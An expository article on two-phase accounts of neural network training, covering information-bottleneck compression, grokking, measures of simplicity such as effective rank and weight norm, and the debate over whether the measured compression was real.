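# Fitting first, simplifying later: two-phase accounts of neural network training and their relation to grokking

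## Memorising, generalising and what "simpler" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Several accounts divide this process into two phases. The network first fits its training examples quickly. It then keeps changing for much longer, although almost no training error remains, and its internal description of the task becomes simpler.

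Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, gave the two-phase idea its best-known early form. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, applied it to grokking, in which a network starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. Grokking looks like the second phase seen in isolation. Researchers disagree about whether the simplification causes the late improvement, results from it or only accompanies it. The disagreement is hard to follow because they use "simpler" for at least six different quantities.

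### A table with holes in it

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. This is why five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 5, there are only 25 sums, which fit in a small table, shown here with five cells blank.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
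| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

The 20 filled cells are the training data. The blank cells are the test data, which are used only to check what the network has learned, not to adjust its weights. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared filling in the blanks to solving a Sudoku. This is harder than it looks because their network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 3 comes after 2.

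One way to fit the 20 known cells is to store each answer in a lookup table. A network that does this scores perfectly on the training data but can only guess the blanks, and it will get about one in five right. Another way is to add the two numbers and subtract 5 if the total is 5 or more. This rule gives the right answer for all the known cells and the blanks. The lookup table is a memorising solution and the rule is a generalising solution. Both have the same training accuracy, so something other than training accuracy must move a network from one to the other.

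For each pair of numbers, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss measures how far off these probabilities are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is about 1.61 when that probability is 0.2 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Accuracy measures only how often the right answer gets the highest probability, so a network can reach 100% training accuracy before its loss stops falling.

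Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which reduces the computation per step but adds noise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the second phase to this noise. Grokking does not seem to require it. The networks in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) grokked even though every training step used the full training set.

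Many of these experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the loss. Mehendale and Chopra trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with weight decay that multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient updates would shrink to 2% of its starting size by step 4,000.

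A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's representation of the input.

With plenty of training data, test accuracy tends to climb alongside training accuracy. In grokking, it climbs much later. In one modular addition run in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the network memorised its training data in fewer than 300 steps but took about 7,000 to do as well on unseen sums. Power and colleagues, who named the effect, reported one case in which generalising took roughly a thousand times as many steps as memorising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, stresses that this delay defines grokking, and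 that neither a high final test accuracy nor just any late improvement is enough. The measured length of the delay depends partly on the test accuracy threshold, which is 100% for Notsawo and colleagues and 95% for Mehendale and Chopra. The delay also depends on weight decay. Pearce and colleagues found that a network with too little never leaves its memorising solution, one with more groks, one with still more generalises straight away, and one with too much learns nothing.

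### Six meanings of "simpler"

Pearce and colleagues built a task where the simplification is visible in the weights. The input is a string of thirty ones and zeros, and the network must determine whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones; the other 27 are irrelevant. While the network is memorising its 1,200 training strings, it has large weights on all thirty digits. By the time it generalises, the weights on the irrelevant digits have dropped to almost zero.

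Most networks are not so legible, and researchers fall back on general measures. The 2017 claim rests on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input $X$ and a layer's representation $T$,

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=H(X)-H(X\mid T),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input and $H(X\mid T)$ is the part of it that remains for someone who knows the representation.

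Suppose all 25 sums in the table are equally likely. Identifying one takes $\log_2 25$, or about 4.64 bits, so a layer with a different representation for every pair of numbers carries 4.64 bits about the input. Now suppose a layer keeps only the total modulo 5. Five pairs share each representation, which leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the input. The mutual information between the layer and the input is therefore also 2.32 bits, exactly enough to specify the answer. The layer has lost half the information about the input but none about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for this pattern when they plotted layers on what they call the information plane.

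Reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged. A layer that turns the 25 pairs into 25 jumbled codes carries the same 4.64 bits as one that sets them out in order. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concede that, without noise, the measure cannot distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) points out that it can even be infinite if the representation varies continuously and the network contains no randomness. Researchers therefore add a little noise, or sort the values into bins, before computing it.

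Sakamoto and Sato focus on within-class variance, a geometric measure of how widely the representations of examples with the same label spread around their average. They first divide the representations by the length of the longest one, so that shrinking them all uniformly does not count as tighter clustering. In the table, the five sums whose answer is 3 form one class, and the network becomes simpler in this sense as their representations move closer together. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the representations of the training examples in each class converge to a single point. Tight clusters among training examples do not guarantee tight clusters among unseen examples, which are the ones that matter for generalisation.

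Other measures concern the weights themselves. The simplest is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay directly reduces. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) locates overfitting solutions at norms above a critical value, so a falling norm is an obvious candidate for what "simplifying" means.

Effective rank takes more explaining. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ are those amounts. Ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero, however tiny they are. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a softer count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get its share $p_i$, then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

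$$\mathrm{ER}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, an entropy of $\ln 4$ and an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17 and an effective rank of about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the measure with a four-by-four matrix whose rows become more alike as a correlation parameter grows. Its effective rank is 4 at a correlation of zero, about 3.1 at 0.5 and about 1.5 at 0.9, while its ordinary rank is 4 in all three cases.

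DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, ask instead how short a description of the weights could be. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that prints them, but no algorithm can compute this in general, so they use an upper bound. They coarsen the weights as far as they can without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance, compress the result with an ordinary file compressor, and record the size. Their reference point for memorising is a lookup table, since it takes as many bits as the answers it stores. In one of their tasks, addition modulo 113 with a fifth of the addition table used for training, storing the roughly 2,550 training answers at 6.8 bits each takes some 17,000 bits, while a program for the rule needs little more than the number 113.

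The last measure applies most cleanly to networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any given input, each neuron in such a network is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network computes a single linear function, and the part of input space that shares a pattern is called a linear region. For example, with one input and three neurons that switch at different points, the graph is a line with three kinks and four regions. Fewer regions make a smoother function, but the number can vary across input space. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that late in training the network becomes simpler around the training examples, where regions become sparser, and more complicated along the decision boundary, the border between inputs that it classifies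 differently, where they become denser.

### The measures can disagree

These six quantities need not fall together. Doubling every weight in a matrix doubles its norm but leaves its effective rank unchanged. In real training, a network can even become more complex by its norm while becoming simpler by its effective rank. This happened in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that here has a single hidden layer, which Mehendale and Chopra trained alongside their transformer. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the norm of the MLP's first weight matrix rose from 726 to 1,040, while the effective rank fell from about 115 to 105. The leading directions had grown and the weaker ones had kept their size.

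Pearce and colleagues likewise found generalising solutions that had large weight norms and an orderly internal pattern built from a few frequencies. Weight decay does not guarantee a short description either. According to DeMoss and colleagues, a network can still store a lot of fine detail in small weights.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) suggests that a solution that generalises need not be low rank. The study took a network that had grokked, subtracted its starting weights from its final ones, and kept only the strongest directions of the difference in each matrix. Accuracy was at chance with 64 of 128 directions and above 99% with all 128. I would treat this result with caution, because if weight decay has erased the random starting weights, the subtraction puts them back with the sign reversed, and random weights spread over every direction. Networks can also simplify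 before they generalise. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites earlier work in which neural collapse emerged while the network was still memorising.

### What would show that simplification is the cause

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If a falling effective rank makes a network generalise, the fall should begin before test accuracy rises. Seeing this order in a single run is weak evidence, because the fall could instead follow memorisation after a fixed delay. Repeating the run from different random starting weights helps to separate the two explanations. The 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that grokked had all memorised their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Across these runs, a fall tied to memorisation would come at about the same step, while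 one tied to generalisation would come later in the networks that generalised later.

Complexity and test accuracy are both imperfect guides to when a network learns to generalise. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that complexity at the grokking step can be three to five times its eventual value, so a researcher who stops measuring there will miss most of the fall. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as separate events, and describes cases where leftover fitting of irrelevant detail holds accuracy down after the network has nearly learned the feature. In such cases, complexity could fall before accuracy jumps but after most of the learning has happened.

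Even good evidence about timing establishes only the order of events, so experimenters also need control networks that memorise but never generalise. If these simplify as much as the networks that grok, simplification is not enough to produce generalisation. Experimenters can make such a network by shuffling the labels, which leaves no rule to find, or by reducing weight decay. Both controls are imperfect, because shuffling the labels changes the task and reducing weight decay weakens the pressure that shrinks the weights. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularised networks memorised, stayed complex and never generalised, which is what one would expect if simplification causes generalisation, but also if regularisation causes both.

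Interventions test more directly whether simplification causes grokking. An experimenter can force a network to be simple from the start and see whether it groks sooner, or block the simplification and see whether it groks at all. But interventions rarely change only one thing. A common way to cap the rank of a weight matrix is to write it as the product of two thinner matrices, and Mehendale and Chopra found that this rewriting shifts the time of grokking even without a cap on the rank. A fair comparison therefore uses an uncapped network with the matrix rewritten in the same way. Each intervention also tests only the measure of simplicity it acts on. If a rank cap delays grokking, that counts against low rank as the cause but leaves open whether a shorter description or tighter clusters would have helped.

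## The 2017 claim that networks first fit and then compress

The idea that learning means discarding information is older than deep learning. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and two collaborators turned it into an optimisation problem called the information bottleneck. The method had no killer application at the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), but neural networks later became one.

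### The objective and the plane

Take an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a representation $T$ computed from the input alone. The best representation is the one that minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, which should be small, and the second is the number it keeps about the label, which should be large. The constant $\beta$ sets their relative weight, so one bit about the label is worth $\beta$ bits about the input.

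In the table of sums modulo 5, a layer that stores both numbers keeps 4.64 bits about the input and 2.32 about the label, so it scores $4.64-2.32\beta$. A layer that stores only the total scores $2.32-2.32\beta$, which is always lower, and a layer that gives the same output for every input scores 0. Lower scores are better, so it is best to store only the total when $\beta$ is above 1 and to store nothing when $\beta$ is below 1. In tasks where the input does not fully determine the label, the best representation changes gradually with $\beta$, and the best achievable combinations of input and label information form a smooth curve.

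Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the objective to each layer of a deep network. A layer sees only what the previous layer passes on, so it cannot recover anything already lost. Information about the input and information about the label can therefore only stay level or fall from one layer to the next:

$$I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2)\ge\dots,\qquad I(T_1;Y)\ge I(T_2;Y)\ge\dots$$

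The information plane shows each layer of a network as a point. The horizontal axis measures how much information the layer carries about the input, and the vertical axis measures how much it carries about the label. A good layer is high and far to the left, which means it carries a lot of information about the label and little about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky drew a hypothetical path of layers on this plane, but had not yet measured one.

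Their reason for expecting compression of input information to help was a statistical bound. A network sees only $n$ training examples, so the label information measured on those examples can differ from the true value. The worst-case difference is of the order of

$$\frac{K\,|\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt n},\qquad K\approx 2^{I(X;T)},$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible labels and $K$ is roughly the number of distinct states the layer uses. Each extra bit about the input doubles $K$, and it then takes four times as many examples to get the same guarantee. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". The bound does not support so strong a conclusion. A low ceiling on the difference guarantees that the difference is small, but a high ceiling does not make it large. A layer that keeps a lot of input information loses the guarantee and may still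 generalise perfectly well.

### A task small enough to list every input

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then measured what layers do during training. They chose a task with 12 binary inputs, which gives only 4,096 possible patterns. Each input says whether one of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere is on or off, and the label depends only on features that stay the same when the sphere rotates. This symmetry groups the patterns into 64 classes. Identifying a pattern takes 12 bits and identifying its class takes at most 6, while the label carries about 0.99 bits. A network can therefore discard most of the information in the input and still predict the label.

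The main network was tiny and fully connected, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons and an output layer of 2. The hidden neurons used tanh, a nonlinear function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. They did this 50 times, each time with new random initial weights and a new random choice of training patterns, usually 85% of the total.

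To compute mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's activation fell into. If two input patterns fall into the same bins for every neuron in a layer, they count as the same state of that layer. A layer that gives every pattern its own state has 12 bits of information about the input, and a layer in which each state is shared by two patterns has 11. Researchers long disputed whether such counts reflect a real loss of information. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, later computed the quantity exactly in networks with coarsely rounded activations, and found that the original result was not an artefact of binning but did not hold for all networks.

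The calculation covered all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training. A layer's label information in these plots therefore reflects how well the network could do on the whole task, and it would be low for a network that had only memorised its training patterns.

The plots show the 50 networks at three moments:

- **At the start**, the first hidden layer has nearly all the information about both input and label, because even random weights preserve most of it. The deeper layers have lost much of it, and label information drops steeply from layer to layer.
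- **After 400 epochs** (an epoch is one pass through the training data), label information has risen sharply. The deeper layers also carry more information about the input than they did at the start.
- **After 9,000 epochs**, the points have moved left. The layers have shed information about the input while keeping, or slightly increasing, their information about the label. The 50 networks have ended up close together despite their different starting weights.

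The early rise in input information is expected if the random starting weights have lost information about the label, because a deep layer can then recover it only by letting more of the input through. Sakamoto and Sato derive the same condition in a later analysis, and add that a network whose starting weights already preserve enough information does not need this rise. The long decrease that followed was surprising, because nothing in the loss favors discarding information about the input.

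Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also checked whether the trained layers were close to the best possible trade-off. For each layer, they used the probabilities of the labels given its state to calculate the ideal way of assigning inputs to states, then found the value of $\beta$ at which this ideal best matched the real layer. The layers lay very close to the theoretical curve, with smaller values of $\beta$ deeper in the network. Choosing $\beta$ separately for each layer makes a good match easier, but the slope of the curve at each point also agreed with the chosen value.

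### From gradient noise to compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposed explanation starts with the noise that random batches add to the gradients. For each layer, they compared the size of the average gradient with how much the gradient varied between batches.

Early in training, the average gradient is much larger than the fluctuations between batches, so the weights move steadily in a consistent direction and the training error falls. This is the drift phase, and it accounts for the rise in label information. At about epoch 350, the fluctuations become larger than the average gradient, which is now small because few errors remain. The weights then move mostly at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this the diffusion phase, and it begins at roughly the epoch when the layers start to lose information about the input.

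The next step uses an idea from statistical physics. Random motion spreads the weights over all the settings that keep the training error low, and their distribution eventually becomes as disordered as that constraint allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that this also maximises $H(X\mid T)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. Since $H(X)$ is fixed at 12 bits, input information must then fall.

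The weak point in the argument is the step from disorder in the weights to uncertainty about the input. These are different things, and the argument needs a reason why the first should produce the second. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call the explanation heuristic and note that the 2017 paper did not derive it rigorously.

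Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes later work on the theory, tries to supply one. It splits the weights into their values at the end of the drift phase and the random wandering since then. The input to the next layer is then a signal, produced by the old weights, plus a disturbance, produced by the wandering. If the disturbance behaves like independent noise, the information that passes between the layers is at most

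$$\frac12\sum_i\log_2\Big(1+\frac{A_i}{\lambda_i}\Big),$$

where $A_i$ is the strength of the signal in direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ the strength of the noise. A direction in which the signal is fifteen times as strong as the noise can pass 2 bits, and one in which they are equal can pass half a bit. In directions that matter for the label, the training error keeps the wandering small. In the others it keeps growing, and their contribution shrinks towards zero.

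This is a clearer account of why the loss should be selective, but it rests on strong assumptions. The derivation needs very wide layers, but the hidden layers in the 2017 network had at most ten neurons. Treating the wandering as noise is also a problem, because at any given moment the weights are fixed and the same input always produces the same output. The part of the output that comes from the wandering still depends on the input, so in principle it carries information that the bound leaves out.

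The experimental support for the idea that noise drives compression is a correlation. Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size, which changes how noisy the gradients are, and found a roughly linear relationship between when compression started and when the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio dropped. This would be expected if noise drives compression, but also if both changes begin when the training error becomes small and batch size affects when that happens.

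### Why more layers should speed it up

Diffusion creates disorder more and more slowly. On Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits to remove, and they used this as a new argument for deep networks. Suppose each bit doubles the time. Removing 6 bits in a single layer then takes $2^6=64$ units. Three layers that remove 2 bits each need only $2^2=4$ units per layer, or 12 in total even if they work one after another.

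Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on six networks with one to six hidden layers. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy read the plots as showing that the last hidden layer of the deepest network reached its maximum label information, about 0.7 bits, after roughly 400 epochs, while the network with one hidden layer never reached that level. Compression was also faster in the deeper networks. However, the comparison does not isolate depth. The first hidden layer always had 12 neurons and each further layer had two fewer than the one before, so the deeper networks also ended in narrower layers.

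In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv replaces the exponential law with a power law in which $K$ hidden layers shorten training by a factor of $K^{1/\alpha}$. The theory puts $\alpha$ at 0.5 or less, which makes the speed-up at least $K^2$, and it keeps an exponential gain only for an unusually slow kind of diffusion. The fitted value on the 12-input task was 0.55, at which five layers would train about 19 times as fast as one, a little short of the predicted minimum of 25. The measured speed-up is more convincing than the derivation, because the printed formula makes a larger compression take less time, while the argument depends on it taking more.

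### With 5% of the data, compression did harm

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also trained the network on only 5% of the patterns, about 205 of them. Popular accounts usually omit this experiment, although it matters more for the link with generalisation than anything else in the paper.

The fitting phase looked much the same as before, with label information rising in the first few hundred epochs. Then the layers began to compress, and their label information fell sharply. Label information is measured over all 4,096 patterns, so the fall means the layers were losing distinctions the network needed for patterns it had not seen. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the overfitting mainly to the compression phase and observed that stopping training early would avoid it. The thesis repeated this interpretation four years later.

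Their mechanism suggests why this happens. Diffusion preserves whatever keeps the training error low and erodes the rest. If the training set contains 85% of the patterns, a distinction that isn't needed to keep the training error low probably isn't needed for the task either. With only 5%, diffusion can erode many distinctions that are useful for the task but aren't needed to fit the training set.

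The table of sums modulo 5 gives an extreme case. Suppose the training data consist only of the top row, where the first number is always 0. A layer that keeps only the second number fits all five examples. Over the whole table, it is exactly as compressed as a layer that keeps the sum, since both carry 2.32 bits about the input. But the layer that keeps the second number carries no information about the label, because every sum is equally likely whatever the second number is.

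So the amount of input information a network has discarded is not enough to determine whether it generalises, because it also matters which information was discarded. The second term of the bottleneck objective accounts for this, but only when computed over the whole task, and a network in training has access only to its training examples.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also trained networks on samples ranging from 3% to 85% of the patterns. With more data, the layers held more information about the label. The middle layers also held more information about the input, because a larger sample reveals more details relevant to the label. Among these networks, those that generalised better had compressed their middle layers less. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a replication with 30% of the data in which the network compressed but still overfitted badly.

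The thesis contains a stronger version of the 2015 bound, under which each bit of compression helps as much as doubling the number of training examples. The bound comes with the caveat that a network learns its representation from the same examples it is then judged on, which can lead to considerable overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv answers that the diffusion phase prevents this, but that is hard to reconcile with the 5% experiment in the same thesis, where the overfitting appeared during diffusion.

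Little of this reached the wider audience. Quanta Magazine described compression as the phase in which a network becomes good at generalising, and quoted Tishby's view that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". It also reported that in a newer experiment, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv trained a network with 330,000 connections on handwritten digits and found the two phases even more sharply separated.

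### How the setting differs from grokking

The 2017 networks were not grokking, although their training resembled it. De Mello Koch and Ghosh later used the information plane to compare the time scales of grokking and compression.

Generalisation came early in these experiments. With 85% of the data, label information over all the patterns rose during the first few hundred epochs, as the network fitted the training set. It rose somewhat further during compression, but there was no long period in which training accuracy was perfect and test accuracy stayed at chance. With 5% of the data, the network fitted the small training set, kept changing for thousands of epochs, and got worse on unseen patterns, which looks like the reverse of grokking.

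The proposed cause also differs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used no weight decay and saw no fall in the weight norm, and their explanation depends on noise from random batches. Many grokking experiments rely on weight decay instead. Some networks grok without batch noise, so this noise cannot be the general cause of grokking, though it may contribute in some settings.

The tasks also differ. Tishby thought the theory suited problems such as vision and speech, where a network can remove noise from the input without hurting its answers, but he expected networks to do badly at "logical problems that are very sensitive to changes in one variable". Modular addition, which became the standard task for studying grokking, is such a problem because changing either number always changes the answer.

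## The dispute over whether the compression was real

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby built their networks from tanh neurons, whose output levels off near −1 and 1. Many practical networks instead use the ReLU, which levels off only on the negative side. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code with both. The tanh network fitted and then compressed, as before, but the hidden layers of the ReLU network never compressed.

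They first presented this work in 2018, and their objections went beyond the choice of neuron. They argued that compressing input information does not explain why networks generalise, and that the noise from random batches does not cause the compression.

### One neuron and thirty bins

A ReLU output has no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues took the largest value that any neuron reached during training and divided the range below it into 100 equal bins. With these bins, input information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using an estimator that adds a little noise instead of sorting values into bins. Only the output layer of the MNIST ReLU network compressed, and its neurons level off at both ends.

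To find out why, they studied a single hidden neuron with one input and one weight. The effect is easy to reproduce by hand with eight equally likely inputs (±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8). The neuron multiplies each input by the weight and applies tanh. The outputs are then sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, as in the 2017 experiment. Identifying one of the eight inputs takes 3 bits.

| Weight | Outputs for 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | Bins used (both signs) | Measured information |
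|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020, 0.040, 0.060, 0.080 | 4 | 1.8 bits |
| 1 | 0.197, 0.380, 0.537, 0.664 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 3 | 0.537, 0.834, 0.947, 0.984 | 6 | 2.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 2 | 1 bit |

As the weight grows, the measured information rises and then falls, as in fitting followed by compression. Yet the eight outputs remain distinct from one another at every weight, so the exact output always determines the input. At weight 10, the four positive outputs all lie in the last bin, and separating them would take about 163,000 equal-width bins.

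A ReLU neuron maps the four negative inputs to zero, so its output carries at most 2 bits of information about the input. The measured information rises to that level as the weight grows and then stays there. Only this neuron actually loses information, even though its measurements show no compression.

Saxe and colleagues' histograms show something similar in a full network, where the tanh neurons move onto the flat parts of the curve during training. Neurons there are saturated and pass back very small gradients, which is also a simpler explanation for why learning slows down in the compression phase.

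### Why the true value does not change

The one-neuron example reflects a general problem. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that if such a network uses an always-increasing function such as tanh, then for almost all choices of weights, different inputs produce different representations in every layer, even a layer with only a few neurons. The mutual information between the input and each layer therefore equals the entropy of the input, which is 12 bits at every epoch for the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task.

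If the inputs vary continuously, the true value is infinite, because an exact real number can carry unlimited detail. Training cannot change the true value, whether the inputs are continuous or discrete. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the 2017 curves with smaller and smaller bins, they approached a flat line at 12 bits.

Shwartz-Ziv replies that computers store numbers with finite precision, so a saturated layer can really merge different inputs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) did find saturated activations that were identical even as 64-bit numbers. But 30 bins are far coarser than 64-bit numbers, and in the example at weight 10, even 32-bit numbers would still separate all eight outputs.

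Some networks actually use coarse rounding, and the objection does not apply to them. Lorenzen and colleagues computed the information exactly for 8-bit networks and found that the last tanh hidden layer compressed but the ReLU hidden layers did not. However, their method gave only trivial information planes for a simple convolutional network, a type common in image recognition.

Bins and added noise also make the result depend on the network's internal scale. If the first layer's weights in a two-layer linear network are doubled and the second layer's are halved, the network gives the same answers and so generalises equally well. But the first layer's outputs are twice as far apart, so a fixed amount of noise blurs them less and the measured information goes up. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that differ only in this way.

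### Compression without noise, and generalisation without compression

Saxe and colleagues tested whether batch noise causes compression by training networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked the start of compression to a drop in the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio, but that drop appeared in every network, including those that never compressed.

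They also objected to the theory's inference from disorder in the weights to uncertainty about the input. The inference is weak because disorder in the weights describes how much separate training runs differ, while uncertainty about the input concerns a single trained network.

Saxe and colleagues also challenged the link between compression and generalisation. They trained linear networks, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function, because the information in them can be calculated exactly if a fixed amount of noise is assumed. Two such networks followed similar paths on the information plane without compressing, yet one generalised well and the other overfitted substantially. Compression can also accompany overfitting, as it did in the 2017 runs on 5% of the patterns. Saxe and colleagues saw the same with 30%, though they call the overfitting modest.

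A network still seems to need to ignore irrelevant inputs to generalise well, so Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the answer and 70 that were noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant inputs kept rising, and the total showed no compression phase. The network therefore lost irrelevant information while it was still fitting, which is hard to reconcile with any account that puts simplification in a separate later phase. The result also means that a total over all inputs can fail to show the compression of irrelevant ones.

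Invertible networks are a harder case for the 2017 theory. They lose no information, since the input can be reconstructed from their layers, yet they have classified images about as well as the best ordinary networks of their time. Shwartz-Ziv suggests that they gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components, so that the final classification step can drop the irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but it puts the compression in the final step, whereas the theory had put it in the hidden layers.

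### Better estimators gave mixed results

Defenders of the theory answered that Saxe and colleagues had measured ReLU networks badly. The largest activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the bins cover the full range up to the largest value reached anywhere in the network during training, all the activations in a layer with small values may fall into the lowest bin.

Chelombiev and colleagues fixed this by setting new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With at least eight such bins, the estimate for the tanh neuron in the example would be 3 bits at every weight. They also adapted the noise-based estimator by scaling its noise to the layer's largest activation. They trained small networks on the 2017 task, with 50 random starts for each type of neuron.

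Some ReLU networks now did compress, occasionally before they had started fitting. Others only gained information about the input, and some hardly changed. Averaged over the 50 initializations, the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Tanh networks still compressed most, but networks with some other activation functions that do not level off at both ends also compressed. Compression therefore does not require saturation, but these results do not support a regular two-phase pattern.

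Chelombiev and colleagues found that ReLU networks with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that is closely related to weight decay, compressed strongly late in training. Their test accuracy kept improving instead of falling from overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv cites a similar result by Elad and colleagues, whose ReLU networks compressed on MNIST with weight decay but not without it. This may matter for grokking, but the penalty could cause both the compression and the better accuracy. Without the penalty, Chelombiev and colleagues found that accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

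Shwartz-Ziv lists other studies that found compression in ReLU networks, and adds an experiment he ran with Tishby and Amichai Painsky on ResNet-32, a 32-layer ReLU network, trained on small colour images. The network was too large for them to estimate the mutual information directly, so they tracked an upper bound on it, which fell in most layers during the diffusion phase. This does not show that the mutual information itself fell, because it could have been well below the bound all along. Some of the other studies tracked a lower bound, which can fall even if the mutual information above it does not.

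The list also includes an early version of Goldfeld and colleagues' paper as evidence of compression with ReLU. In the published version, however, they report almost no compression in the ReLU networks they trained on the 2017 task. On generalisation, Shwartz-Ziv concedes that later studies have found mixed results, and asks whether poor estimators or loose bounds explain this.

### What the bins were measuring

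Goldfeld and colleagues changed the networks instead of the estimator. They added a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden neuron during both training and testing. With this noise, the layers do lose information, and the mutual information is finite and can change.

They first checked that the noise did not change the networks too much. On MNIST, convolutional networks made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5. The internal representations also stayed similar when the noise was small. Measuring the information was harder. For one small network, their worst-case theory required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

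Their simplest experiment shows where the compression comes from. They trained one noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. With the weight at zero, all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises. Then the three inputs of the first class reach the flat end of the tanh curve one after another, and their outputs come so close that the noise makes them indistinguishable. Each merger appears as a dip in the information.

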